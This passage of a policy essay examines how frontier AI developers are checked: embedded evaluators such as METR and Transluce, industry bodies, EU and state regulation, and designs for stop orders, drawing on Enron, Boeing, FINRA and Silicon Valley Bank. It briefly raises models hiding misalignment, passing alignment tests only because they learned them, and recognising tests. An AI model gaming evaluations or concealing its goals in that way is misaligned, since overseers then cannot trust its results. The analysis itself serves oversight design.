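All these arrangements depend on the host company's goodwill. The Transluce pilot lasts six weeks, so OpenAI can end the relationship by not renewing it, although the two intend to do a fuller assessment in early 2027. METR's ongoing access to Anthropic rests only on Anthropic's promise. Anthropic has compared METR to the supervisors who sit inside banks, whom the banks can't remove. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, objects to the comparison because Anthropic could revoke any authority METR has.

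### What evaluators ask for

Evaluators have tried to agree on their own minimum terms. Transluce founded and chairs the AI Evaluator Forum, a network of evaluators. In December 2025 the forum published AEF-1, which covers access, independence and transparency. Transluce's *Governance* page describes it as a standard and checklist for independent third-party evaluations.

The OpenAI pilots do best on transparency, because Apollo and Transluce may explain publicly how OpenAI's limits affected their conclusions. They do worse on independence, since OpenAI approves Transluce's staff and rules on its requests. The evaluators themselves say access is the weakest point. METR has better access at Anthropic, but Anthropic can still remove the evidence behind a conclusion. Transluce will document how its working conditions at OpenAI compare with AEF-1, so readers can check them item by item.

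In September 2026 the forum followed with *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators*, an open letter in which more than 200 researchers and others called on every frontier developer to admit independent evaluators. No developer has to comply with either document. Evaluators plainly had less access than they needed in 2026, though they have an interest in asking for more than they need.

Access is of limited use without good methods for testing models. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, the researcher Ajeya Cotra (2026) worries that talk of auditing is premature. An accountant can compare a company's books with its bank statements, but nobody has a settled way to measure whether a powerful model would try to escape human control. A good score on an alignment test may mean only that the model learned to pass such tests during training.

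### METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk report

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) examines the danger of misalignment, in which a model pursues goals or uses methods that its developer did not intend. Anthropic argues that the risk is low because its models are unlikely to have strong covert abilities, severe hidden misalignment is very unlikely, and safeguards would probably prevent catastrophic harm from several other kinds of misalignment.

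METR published its assessment in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed, as a best guess, that the risk of catastrophe was low in July. They based this mainly on the models' limited abilities and put much less weight on the safeguards or the alignment training, so the reassurance weakens as models become more capable. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that the company's methods would detect a higher risk.

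METR's reviewers had read the internal version of the report, which included examples that Anthropic left out of the public version. Those examples led them to think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

METR did this review before it received employee-like access and worked only from the report. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact the review and did neither. Jurkovic and colleagues made small changes to wording and method after Anthropic's comments but kept their conclusions. Anthropic's willingness to let such a critical review be published is some evidence of good faith, though readers can't know whether it would have vetoed or redacted a more damaging one.

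The first reviews with high access appeared on 5 November. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) again agreed that catastrophic risk had been low. It also found that the models had plausibly already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for AI that speeds up AI research.

This time much less of the evidence reached the public. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (METR, 2026) says that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR could publish its main conclusions and list what it was not free to discuss. Anthropic said it wanted to keep out information that could help other developers move faster. This is plausible, since a detailed account of how to speed up AI research would be useful to any rival. But METR also says that much of the redacted evidence has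 several reasonable interpretations, so another expert might have read it differently if it had been published. Cotra had argued in September that nobody can develop safety standards while the public has to rely on opaque judgement.

### Who chooses and pays the checker

Anthropic chose both METR and Accenture, and it pays Accenture. According to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years to build capacity for this work. Anthropic's share is about $200 million a year. By comparison, METR reported in August that it had raised commitments of about $71 million in six months.

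Accenture also earns money by helping companies adopt AI, so a report that frightened customers could hurt that business. Anthropic concedes that there is no settled way to fund independent evaluation, and Stanciuc (2026) notes in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* that Anthropic would prefer pooled or government money.

Evaluators can also have social ties to AI companies, and some critics expect these to make them too gentle with developers. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that some of those employees work in the same shared research centre as METR. Gyges points out that an accountant who had lived with or dated people at a client would normally have to stand aside. Other critics suspect evaluators of exaggerating the danger. *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reports attacks on some evaluators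 for their closeness to effective altruism, a movement that takes the risk of AI catastrophe very seriously.

### Licensed verifiers and regulatory markets

Governments could license private auditors, called independent verification organisations, which would compete to certify developers against safety outcomes set by the state. Gillian Hadfield, who with Freedman criticised laboratories for assessing themselves, developed the idea under the name "regulatory markets". Developers would have to buy oversight from one of these licensed private regulators, and the government would hold the regulators to account.

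Ball prefers a voluntary version, in which a developer that meets a higher standard of care would gain protection from lawsuits over customers' misuse of its models. He was a fellow at Fathom, a nonprofit that promotes the approach, when he wrote the proposal. He and others argue that private verifiers understand the technology better than agencies do, and that rules fixed in advance go out of date.

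Some legislators support outside verification of AI developers. AI Frontiers' *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* reports that Connecticut has created a pilot in which a state department may approve up to five verifiers. In Congress, the FRONTIER Act, which succeeded the draft Great American AI Act, would require the largest developers to hire licensed verifiers. AI Frontiers reports that California's bill SB 813 failed, but the policy writer Anton Leicht counts California among the states that have adopted the approach.

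AI Frontiers objects that developers would still typically select and pay the verifier, and proposes compulsory insurance instead. Developers could shop for lenient verifiers. Suppose each of five licensed verifiers would wrongly certify an unsafe developer 20 per cent of the time, and their errors are independent. An unsafe developer that can try all five would then get a certificate 67 per cent of the time. A public register of refusals would make this kind of shopping harder.

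The prospect of repeat business can corrupt a verifier even when the developer hasn't shopped around for a lenient one. If a verifier earns $10 million a year from a developer and will keep the contract for five more years only if it certifies, refusing an undeserved certificate costs it $50 million. If one in twenty wrongly granted certificates is discovered, the penalty has to exceed $1 billion to make granting them unprofitable on average.

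Supporters reply that the government can withdraw a lenient verifier's licence. This should work where failures are frequent enough to measure, as with self-driving car crashes. It is much less reassuring for catastrophes, because a careless verifier and a careful one could have the same clean record for years.

### Enron's auditor

Enron, a Texas energy company, used partnerships run by its own finance staff to hide debts and losses, and went bankrupt in December 2001. Arthur Andersen, one of the world's five largest accounting firms, had approved its accounts. In 2000 Enron paid Andersen $52 million, more than half of it for work other than the audit. The Powers report (2002), an inquiry commissioned by Enron's board, found that Andersen had billed $5.7 million for advice on some of the same partnerships, on top of its regular audit fee. Andersen therefore had to audit transactions it had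 helped to design.

In February 2001 senior Andersen partners discussed whether to drop Enron as a client, noted that its fees could reach $100 million a year, and kept it. The next month, after Enron complained about Carl Bass, an Andersen accounting specialist who had objected to its methods, the firm took him off Enron's work.

Andersen's reputation was worth far more to it than one client's fees, and the firm collapsed within a year of Enron's bankruptcy. But the partners who dealt with Enron had more to gain from that client than from the good name of a firm with tens of thousands of employees. A large consultancy that evaluates an AI company could face the same problem.

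### Boeing's delegated certification

The US Federal Aviation Administration has long let manufacturers' employees check some of their own company's designs on its behalf. Boeing used this arrangement for the 737 MAX, whose flight-control software could push the nose down because of a single faulty sensor. Two of the aircraft crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people.

A 2020 report by the US House Transportation Committee found that a Boeing test pilot in a simulator had taken more than ten seconds to respond when the software activated unexpectedly, and had judged the result catastrophic. Boeing did not tell the FAA, although some of the Boeing employees who were supposed to represent the agency knew. In a 2016 Boeing survey of employees in this role, 39 per cent of respondents had perceived undue pressure, and 29 per cent worried about what would happen if they reported it.

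Delegation was only part of the problem, because FAA managers had also overruled their own technical experts at Boeing's request. Being paid by the government therefore did not guarantee independence. An advisory committee set up by the transport secretary had concluded earlier in 2020 that the delegation system was sound and that ending it would not make flying safer. After the House investigation, Congress kept delegation but required the FAA to approve the individuals who do the delegated work, and made it illegal for their managers to interfere with them.

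Unlike Boeing's delegates, embedded evaluators from a nonprofit are not paid by the company they check, but they too depend on it for information. Boeing's test result stayed inside the company because the people who had it did not pass it on. Rules that discourage staff from speaking freely to evaluators make this more likely to happen at AI companies.

### Loosening the tie

The best evidence on remedies comes from factories in the Indian state of Gujarat, which had to hire and pay private auditors to measure their pollution. In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors*, Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and colleagues (2013) ran an experiment with 473 plants. For some of them, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central pool and measured some of the chimneys again to check the auditors' readings. Under the old rules, auditors reported that 7 per cent of plants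 broke the limit on particles in smoke, although 59 per cent did. Auditors under the new rules were 80 per cent less likely to pass a plant falsely, and the plants they audited polluted less.

The researchers changed several things at once, so nobody can tell how much random assignment achieved on its own. Smoke is also easier to re-measure than a model's intentions. Even so, assignment and pooled fees look like the most promising remedies for AI, because they remove the reward for leniency. Developers could pay a levy in proportion to their computing power, and a third party could assign the evaluators. After Enron, the United States funded a new audit regulator through a levy on listed companies, although each company still pays its own auditor.

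Rotating evaluators reduces the influence of personal ties more than the influence of money. In 2009 David Beim, a finance professor, studied the New York Federal Reserve's supervision of banks for its president, and one official told him that capture set in within three weeks on the job. Regular rotation would help, but each newcomer has to learn the company's systems again, and a six-week pilot leaves little time for that. Leicht also sees value in familiarity, since staff talk more openly to evaluators they know. As a compromise, American law requires the lead partner on an audit to change every five years but lets the firm stay. In AI, it is feasible to rotate individuals now, but rotating whole organisations is harder because so few could do the full job. Leicht thinks METR is the closest, Apollo Research is getting there, and the others are far from it.

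Later employment is harder to restrict. American law bars an audit firm from auditing a listed company if one of the company's top finance officers worked on its audit for that firm during the previous year. OpenAI's protocols for evaluators include cooling-off periods and disclosure of conflicts. But frontier developers most want to hire the people best able to judge their models, and they pay much more than nonprofits do. A long ban on taking those jobs would drive some of these people away from evaluation. A one-year wait, with evaluators paid from the common pool in the meantime, would be a reasonable restriction that still kept most of them in the field.

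### Warnings without the power to stop

An auditor's warning may change nothing even if it reaches the people who can act on it. A Senate subcommittee found in 2002 that Enron's auditor, Andersen, had told the board's audit committee in 1999 that many of the company's accounting practices were high risk, but the directors let the practices continue.

Most AI evaluators can do no more than Andersen did then. METR found it plausible that Anthropic had crossed an early warning threshold, but only Anthropic could decide how to respond. Transluce is in a somewhat stronger position because its unredacted findings go to OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, which has the authority to order a stop. A licensed verifier could stop a developer by refusing it a certificate if the law required one for training or release. Under Ball's voluntary scheme, a developer refused a certificate would lose its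 protection from lawsuits but could continue.

Giving METR a permanent veto would make one small nonprofit a single point of failure. It would be safer to let METR order only a short pause, which only others could extend. Leicht wants less than that for now. He would give evaluators the phone number of a government official who can intervene, and the official would decide whether to call the company.

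## Who should supervise: an industry body or a state agency

An evaluator who warns the government needs a public body that can act on the warning. In the European Union, that is the Commission. In the United States, President Trump has mostly left AI companies to supervise themselves. California and New York have passed their own laws, but Congress has not agreed on a federal one.

The table compares four arrangements: the accord that six AI companies signed at the White House in September 2026; FINRA, the industry body that polices American stockbrokers and several AI companies want to copy; the EU's AI Act; and SB 53, California's law on frontier AI developers.

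| | White House accord | FINRA | EU AI Act | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Who writes the rules** | The companies | FINRA, with a federal agency's approval | EU legislators | State legislators, but each company writes its own safety plan |
| **Who inspects** | An auditor the company hires | FINRA | The AI Office | No one routinely; companies send reports to the state |
| **Who can order a stop** | The company | FINRA can suspend or expel a firm | The Commission | No one |
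| **Sanctions** | None | Fines, suspension, expulsion | Fines of up to 3% of global turnover | Fines of up to $1 million per violation |
| **Who hears appeals** | No one | A FINRA council, then the agency, then the courts | The EU's Court of Justice | The courts |
| **Who pays** | The companies | Member firms | Taxpayers | Taxpayers |

### The White House accord

Trump and executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and Elon Musk's xAI, which is now part of SpaceX, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September. ("Super intelligence" is Trump's name for AI in general.) Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes its four commitments:

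- The company monitors what its models can do and how they behave, during training as well as in use, and makes sure that they don't hack into other systems.
- An internal team checks that this monitoring works and that staff fix the problems it finds.
- An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the controls.
- An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of them and makes sure that the company acts.

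Banks have long organised their risk controls in a similar way. Because the accord covers training, it would have applied to the tests behind the Hugging Face break-in. It also lets the outside auditor report directly to directors, so warnings should be more likely to reach them. But the company chooses everyone who checks it, and the signatories will work out the safety standards among themselves.

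The White House announced no means of enforcing the accord. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, sums up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, reports that Trump called the accord "morally binding" and said that outsiders would find it very hard to get into such complex models. Trump named the Justice Department, the FBI and the CIA as the agencies that would deal with bad actors but, as Duball points out, left out the Federal Trade Commission. The commission can sue companies for deceiving customers, which may include breaking a public promise, whereas the FBI normally steps in only when it suspects a crime.

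In October Trump created a task force, the Super Intelligence Force, and named four officials to lead it. It has no statutory authority (Stan, 2026, *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force*). The task force adopted its charter on 15 October and gave itself 120 days, until 12 February 2027, to settle how the government should handle AI. Its leaders warned companies that late notification of incidents "will not be tolerated". One of them, the defence undersecretary Emil Michael, is to build a system for laboratories to warn the government early of breaches and hacks. But the first meeting did not discuss new laws or rules, according to *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026).

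On 3 December the task force and the companies agreed on the first deadlines. By 31 December 2026 each company is to form its internal team, hire an outside auditor and announce a timetable for its technical controls. By 31 January 2027 it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls, and it "will aim" to have a board committee meet to review its compliance, as The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* reports.

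These are deadlines for setting up supervision, and a company could meet all of them without anyone examining a model. Stan (2026) observes in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the pledges remain voluntary and set no date for the auditors to finish. An auditor hired on the last day of December would have a month before the board committee meets, so the committee's first review will probably rest mostly on what the company's own staff tell it.

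### The planned Standards Authority

A self-regulatory organisation is an industry-run body that sets and enforces rules for its members, sometimes under a state agency. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic hope to launch one by early 2027, tentatively called the Standards Authority for Frontier AI. It would set standards for testing models before release and for reporting incidents, and certify outside auditors. Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, reports these plans, citing The Information, and adds that nobody has yet set out the body's enforcement powers.

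The companies had first wanted a body under federal oversight. That plan stalled when a draft executive order failed to win enough support inside the administration. In an early version of the plan, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind proposed in July 2026 that developers submit models up to 30 days before release for reviewers to test for dangerous cyber, biological and deceptive abilities. Taking part would be voluntary at first and later required to sell in the United States, as Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy explain in *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*.

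Google has also proposed a Federal AI Regulation Organization, which the industry would fund and the government would supervise. A developer would certify its own model to the organisation before releasing anything significantly more capable. Established audit firms would visit once a year and would at first check mainly whether the company had followed its own process. Pielemeier, Kakkar and colleagues (2026), in *How AI Companies Want to Be Governed*, contrast this plan with a government power to block releases. A reviewer with 30 days to test a model can find a danger that the developer missed, but an auditor who checks only compliance will pass a company that followed a bad process.

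### How FINRA works and what the state adds

FINRA, the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, oversees more than 3,000 American brokerage firms. It is a private body, but a 1938 law lets such bodies regulate brokers under the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), a federal agency. FINRA drafts a rule and sends it to the SEC, which invites public comment and approves or rejects it. FINRA's examiners then inspect firms. If they find a violation, the case goes to a panel of one FINRA hearing officer and usually two people from the industry. A firm that loses can appeal to a council within FINRA, then to the SEC, and finally to a federal court.

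The most important thing the state adds is compulsory membership. A broker that deals with the public generally has to belong to FINRA, so a firm that FINRA expels loses its business. An AI company expelled from a voluntary Standards Authority could keep releasing models. State backing may also protect members from competition law. If rival AI companies agreed to delay their products, a court might treat the agreement as an illegal cartel. American courts have sometimes exempted arrangements that the SEC supervises.

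The state also supervises the industry body itself, and FINRA's history shows why someone has to. In 1994 the finance professors William Christie and Paul Schultz studied share prices on Nasdaq, an exchange then policed by FINRA's predecessor, the NASD. Dealers could quote prices in eighths of a dollar, but they almost never used odd eighths for 70 of 100 heavily traded shares, which kept the gap between buying and selling prices at 25 cents or more. Dealers in several of the biggest shares began using odd eighths almost as soon as newspapers reported the finding. The SEC investigated and concluded in 1996 that the NASD had failed to police its dealers, who had too much influence over it. The NASD had to separate regulation from running the market and promised to spend another $100 million on enforcement.

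The industry body had missed or tolerated a practice that cost investors money every day. Two outsiders, Christie and Schultz, found it because the prices were public, and a federal agency had the power to impose a remedy. Without government oversight of a Standards Authority, no agency would have that power, and outsiders studying AI companies have much less data than Christie and Schultz had.

American law also limits how quickly a private body can stop a company. FINRA tried to expel the firm Alpine Securities in a fast-track proceeding. In 2024 a federal appeals court held that FINRA probably could not do so before the SEC had reviewed the decision, because a private organisation would otherwise be using government power without government control. An AI body with compulsory membership could face the same objection, so it would need an official who can confirm its stop orders within days.

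FINRA is an imperfect model for supervising AI in other ways. A regulator funded by equal fees from 3,000 firms would lose 0.03 per cent of its income if one left, but a regulator funded by six would lose 17 per cent. Each of the six could therefore threaten to leave while membership was voluntary. Nguyen and colleagues, who include former technical advisers to the National Security Agency and the government's standards institute, warn that a body with early access to every frontier model would become one of the world's most valuable targets for spies. They add that some of its findings would be national secrets.

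They propose splitting the work. Only people paid from outside the AI industry would decide what counts as safe. AI companies would pay for shared testing equipment, and institutions with a record of public service would run the tests. Companies would promise money and access together for several years, so that they could not quietly withdraw either. Because developers change their models so often, the body would certify a company's procedures and continuous monitoring instead of a model's score on one day. This split would make it harder for a company to buy a lenient definition of safety, though the body would still depend on the companies for access.

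### The European AI Office

Under the EU's AI Act, the state itself inspects and punishes. Four bodies share the work, with very unequal powers. The AI Office, part of the European Commission, supervises the companies. The AI Board, with one representative from each member state, advises and coordinates. A scientific panel of up to 60 independent experts can formally alert the Office to a dangerous model. An advisory forum of members from business, civil society and universities gives opinions.

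Suppose several members of the scientific panel learn that a chatbot sold in Europe can guide a beginner through making a nerve agent. The panel sends an alert with its reasons. The Office can demand documents from the developer and, after consulting the Board, test the model or appoint outside experts to do so. If the danger is real, the Commission can order remedies up to a recall. The developer has the right to be heard and can challenge the decision before the EU's Court of Justice, which can cancel, reduce or increase any fine.

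Many regulators learn only what companies tell them, a weakness the scientific panel helps with. The law also requires a developer to notify the Commission within two weeks after a model reaches, or is certain to reach, 10²⁵ operations of training computation, so the Office can know about a large model before customers do. But the panel can only warn, and the Commission alone decides whether to act. If the Commission ignores a sound alert, neither the panel nor the forum can order a recall.

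The Office's first known use of its new powers was to send information requests in August 2026. The September warning that the Commission could recall models has some deterrent value even without a recall, but companies can't yet judge how bad a model would have to be before the Commission acted.

### State laws and the impasse in Congress

California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026. Besides publishing and following a safety plan, the largest developers must tell the state about critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. They must also send the state summaries of the risks from models they use only internally. This last duty covers the kind of model behind the Hugging Face break-in, which a law about products on the market may not cover.

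The weak point is the fine. The maximum penalty for one violation is $1 million, which a company with revenue of $50 billion a year takes in about every ten minutes. The EU's maximum of 3 per cent of annual revenue would cost the same company $1.5 billion, or eleven days' revenue. Even that may be worth paying if breaking the rule puts the company a month ahead of its rivals, so the power to withdraw a model matters more than the fine.

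New York's legislature originally passed a tougher law than California's SB 53. The RAISE Act of June 2025 would have forbidden developers to release a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December on condition that the legislature bring it closer to the California law. The amended version drops the ban and takes effect on 1 January 2027. Developers will have 72 hours to report a safety incident, and fines can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services will oversee developers, but it won't be able to block a release.

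The Great American AI Act appeared in Congress as a draft in June 2026, but its successor, the FRONTIER Act, has not become law. Duball reports that Trump opposes federal legislation, and that House Speaker Mike Johnson considers an earlier House report on AI "rendered obsolete" by the speed of the technology. Parekh (2026) notes in *AI* that Democrats will control both houses from January. They could then pass a bill more easily, but they would need two-thirds of each house to override a presidential veto.

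### Amodei's proposals

Amodei wants much more from the federal government than it has offered. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, published in June 2026, he argued that transparency laws had made sense when nobody knew what form the risks would take. Now that models can find dangerous software flaws, he wants an AI equivalent of the Federal Aviation Administration. Either a government agency or licensed private evaluators could test each model above a set amount of computing power for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that speeds up the other three. The government could block a model that failed or reverse its release.

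Amodei would limit the blocking power to those four dangers and add protection against political favouritism and arbitrary decisions. Without the limit, an official could use the power to punish a chatbot for its politics. That would be harder if the official had to prove, for example, a biological danger.

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on 30 November, goes further and sets out five principles for a law: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on AI that improves itself, and a slower pace at the frontier. Under such a law, the government could block risky training as well as releases. He still opposes a general pause, which he considers infeasible and undesirable because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first.

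The newest element is the speed limit, which would require a developer to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Parekh points out that Anthropic has adopted its own waiting period, but of only 14 days. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) reports that the company may lengthen it over time.

Suppose each model takes 60 days to build, and work on the next one can't start until the new model is allowed to help. Without a wait, a developer produces about six generations a year. A 14-day wait cuts this to about five, a 60-day wait to three, and a 90-day wait to fewer than two and a half. The real effect would be smaller, because staff and older models would keep working during the wait. A 14-day wait therefore seems unlikely to slow development much, though it gives some chance to catch an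 obvious fault.

Anthropic has also put off training its next model by at least six weeks, to January, and moved more than 100 staff to safety work, according to *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026). This is some evidence that Amodei means what he proposes, since a delay costs the company money now. But the company chose the length of both delays and can end them.

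Other companies want less supervision. Pielemeier and colleagues find that OpenAI would build up the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, an existing federal body that tests models, but does not address whether the center should be able to halt a release. Mark Zuckerberg opposes any review before release and thinks that even a month's delay could cause the United States to lose its lead. Meta would instead give the government partly trained models and technical staff during training. Officials could learn a lot from this, but Meta would still decide whether to release a model.

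### Whose interests the rules serve

David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture". In October 2025, he had already accused Anthropic of "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". The argument is that large companies ask for rules they can afford and their smaller rivals can't. It has some merit. If compliance costs $20 million a year, a developer with $50 billion in revenue spends 0.04 per cent of it on compliance, while one with $100 million spends 20 per cent.

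A threshold can remove most of this burden. Amodei's testing rules would apply only to models trained with more than a set amount of computing power, and SB 53 applies its heaviest duties only to developers with revenue above $500 million. A start-up that never trains a very large model would have few duties under either. But whoever sets the threshold can change it, and a rival will cross it at about the time it grows large enough to threaten the leading companies.

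The political scientist Dave Karpf raises a related worry from the opposite political direction. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), he notes that Anthropic was winning the race when its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a slower one, and he objects to an industry that polices itself. A company in first place does gain if everyone slows down together. Amodei acknowledges in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that people accuse Anthropic of regulatory capture when it argues for regulation. His motives don't determine whether the rules are good, though, and a law that he proposed and Congress rewrote would be less suspect than standards that Anthropic, Google and OpenAI wrote for themselves, so the Standards Authority is the riskier design if capture is the main danger.

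Libertarians tend to draw the opposite conclusion. In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* (2026), Juan Londoño of the libertarian Cato Institute calls the White House accord in many ways a positive step towards self-regulation, although he thinks it leaves questions open. Self-regulation lets companies revise a standard in weeks when a new danger appears, and their engineers know which tests a model can cheat. A mistaken industry standard is also easier to repeal than a mistaken law. These advantages are greatest where companies want to avoid the same harm, such as the theft of their models, and much smaller where a company profits from a risk to other people.

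Doubts about the state's expertise are harder to answer. Amodei concedes that regulators often lack the information to make good decisions about complicated trade-offs. Nguyen and colleagues say that the scarcest resource is people who can test frontier models in a scientifically valid way, and that these people increasingly work for private companies. Suppose six developers each release a major model every two months, so the supervisor has 36 reviews to do a year. A team that needs four weeks for a review can do 13 a year, so three teams would just keep up. If reviews take eight weeks, the supervisor needs six teams. Six teams of six specialists would take 36 people, as many as the EU's entire evaluation unit had in August.

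That number is small for a government, so the obstacle is mostly pay and hiring rules. Britain's AI Security Institute, a state body founded in 2023, has recruited researchers from leading laboratories and tests their models. Nguyen and colleagues suggest stable careers, scholarships in return for public service, and conflict-of-interest rules that stop evaluators from using their posts as a step towards a job at a developer. A state agency could also have licensed testers do the technical work and make the decision itself. It would then need enough experts of its own to tell a good test from a bad one, or it would rely on the testers as FAA officials relied on Boeing.

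### Silicon Valley Bank: experts who acted too late

Expertise and legal power are not enough if the supervisor hesitates. Silicon Valley Bank, which served technology companies in California, grew from $71 billion in assets in 2019 to $211 billion in 2021. It put much of its customers' money into long-term bonds, which lost value when interest rates rose in 2022. On 9 March 2023 depositors withdrew more than $40 billion, and the bank expected to lose another $100 billion the next day. Officials closed it on the morning of 10 March.

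The Federal Reserve, which supervised the bank, published a review of its own conduct seven weeks later. Michael Barr, the Fed's vice chair for supervision, blamed the bank's managers first, but he also found that his own staff had not understood how serious the bank's weaknesses were and had not made it fix those they knew about. When the bank failed, it had 31 open findings from supervisors, about three times as many as similar banks had. Staff had noticed problems with interest-rate risk in three successive yearly examinations, but issued no formal finding on them until November 2022. In August 2022 they started work on an agreement to make the bank correct its faults, but seven months later they had still not delivered it.

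Barr's review gives several reasons. Supervisors said they had felt pressure to reduce the burden on banks and to gather more evidence before reaching a conclusion. Rules also took effect slowly as the bank grew, so although it passed $100 billion in assets in 2021, it would not have faced the Federal Reserve's stress test until 2024. Until the day the bank failed, its chief executive sat on the board of the San Francisco Federal Reserve, which supervised it. Such directors have no role in supervising banks, so this may have made no difference, but it did not help public trust. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, also concluded in 2023 that supervisors had failed to escalate their concerns in time.

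The case gives neither side of the argument much support. The supervisors worked for the state, had full access to the bank's books and could have ordered it to change, but they didn't do so in time. An industry body would probably not have been stricter. The review also shows the risk of making a supervisor build a complete case before acting. Each extra month of gathering evidence seemed reasonable, and then the bank lost a quarter of its deposits in a day. An AI developer can change even faster than a bank, since a model that passes its tests in March may have a much stronger successor by May.

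### Designing a usable stop authority

Supervisors are less likely to wait too long if the law specifies in advance what should prompt them to act. After hundreds of American savings banks failed in the 1980s, Congress passed a law in 1991 that requires regulators to take specific steps when a bank's capital falls below set levels. In AI, a trigger might be a model taking over a well-defended network unaided, a company's failure to report a serious incident, or a refusal to let evaluators see records. The supervisor would then have five days to order a stop or publish its reasons for not doing so, so that someone would be accountable for a decision not to act.

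Triggers fail if they measure the wrong thing. The 1991 law did not save Silicon Valley Bank, because accounting rules let the bank leave about $15 billion of losses on its bonds out of its official capital, which looked healthy until the week the bank collapsed. A trigger based on a single safety test has the same weakness if models can recognise the test. The supervisor therefore also needs discretion, under stricter conditions, to act when no trigger has been set off.

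Time limits make that discretion less dangerous. One official could order a 14-day emergency stop on reasonable suspicion, which would lapse unless an independent panel reviewed the evidence and extended it. Under this rule, the American order of 12 June 2026 against Anthropic's models would have expired on 26 June unless the Commerce Department had persuaded a panel to extend it. Officials would also have had a reason to collect evidence at once. To extend a stop to 90 days, officials should have to show the panel that the risk of serious harm is too high to accept, given what the public would lose by waiting.

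An order blocking a model's release should stay in force during an appeal, or the company could release the model before the court ruled. Because the company has to wait, the appeal has to be quick. A judge could hear the company within a week, with secret evidence heard in private, and issue a public ruling that includes as much of the reasoning as is safe to publish. If the government loses, it might have to pay part of the company's costs. This would discourage careless orders, but a large bill could also deter a small agency from issuing sound ones, so the law should cap the amount.

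A supervisor can order a stop that covers only part of a company's work. It could block one dangerous ability, limit a model to vetted customers, or forbid the model's use in building the next one while hospitals keep using it. Developers save copies of a model regularly during training, so a paused run can usually resume from the last copy. The company loses time and pays for idle computers, but it keeps the work. A supervisor can justify acting earlier when less disruptive stops are available.

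The right length for a stop or a waiting period depends on how long a proper check takes. Developers could publish how long each major model took to build, and evaluators how long it took to test. Suppose a model takes 12 weeks to build and six weeks to check, so the evaluators can keep up. If AI tools then cut the building time to four weeks, the evaluators will fall two weeks further behind with every model unless they get more staff, better tools or a longer wait between models. A law could tie the waiting period to the published checking time, so lawmakers would not have to guess now whether 60 or 90 days will be right in 2028.

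A developer might report an early start date for a build to make its pace look slower, and evaluators might exaggerate the time they need. The law would therefore have to define when a build begins and let an outsider audit both figures. The supervisor should also run a yearly drill in which it orders a developer to switch off a test copy of a model and records how many hours pass before the copy is off everywhere.

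## Giving several groups a seat and a vote

A multi-stakeholder body shares the decision to stop a model among groups that want different things, whereas an industry body leaves it to developers and a state agency leaves it to officials. Bengio writes that governments could force AI developers to give board seats to civil society, independent scientists and the international community, to counter the conflict between profit and the public good. He would also let trusted researchers examine a model's code, under technical controls that stop them from taking it away, so that outsiders would not depend on the company's description of it.

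Bengio doesn't say how many seats each group would get or who would fill them, and the effect of the proposal depends on both. If outsiders held three of nine seats, the other six directors could always outvote them, though the three could still read the board's papers. With a majority of five, outsiders could dismiss the chief executive. Directors also normally have to keep a company's secrets, so a scientist who learned of a danger at a board meeting might not be free to warn anyone outside the company. The law that created the seats would have to permit such warnings.

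In German companies with more than 2,000 employees, the law gives workers half the seats on the supervisory board, which appoints and monitors the managers. The chair usually comes from the shareholders' side, however, and can break ties. In *Labor in the Boardroom* (2021), the economists Jäger, Schoefer and Heining studied a weaker rule that gave workers a third of the seats. They compared companies founded shortly before and after Germany dropped the rule for new, smaller stock corporations in 1994. Those with worker directors invested more in buildings and equipment and paid about the same wages. Compulsory seats therefore need not seriously harm a company. But a director from a charity may vote for delay more readily than a worker would, because the director loses nothing if the company fails, while the worker loses a job.

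### Seats, votes and real power

The designers of a multi-stakeholder body must decide which groups get seats, who picks the members, how votes count, which decisions are binding, who pays and who can dissolve the body. Three bodies settled these questions very differently: Meta's Oversight Board, which reviews decisions about posts on Facebook, Instagram and Threads; the AI ethics council Google set up in 2019; and ICANN, the nonprofit that coordinates internet names.

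| | Meta's Oversight Board | Google's council | ICANN |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Who has seats** | 21 experts from around the world | Eight outside experts | Internet businesses, technical groups and users; governments advise |
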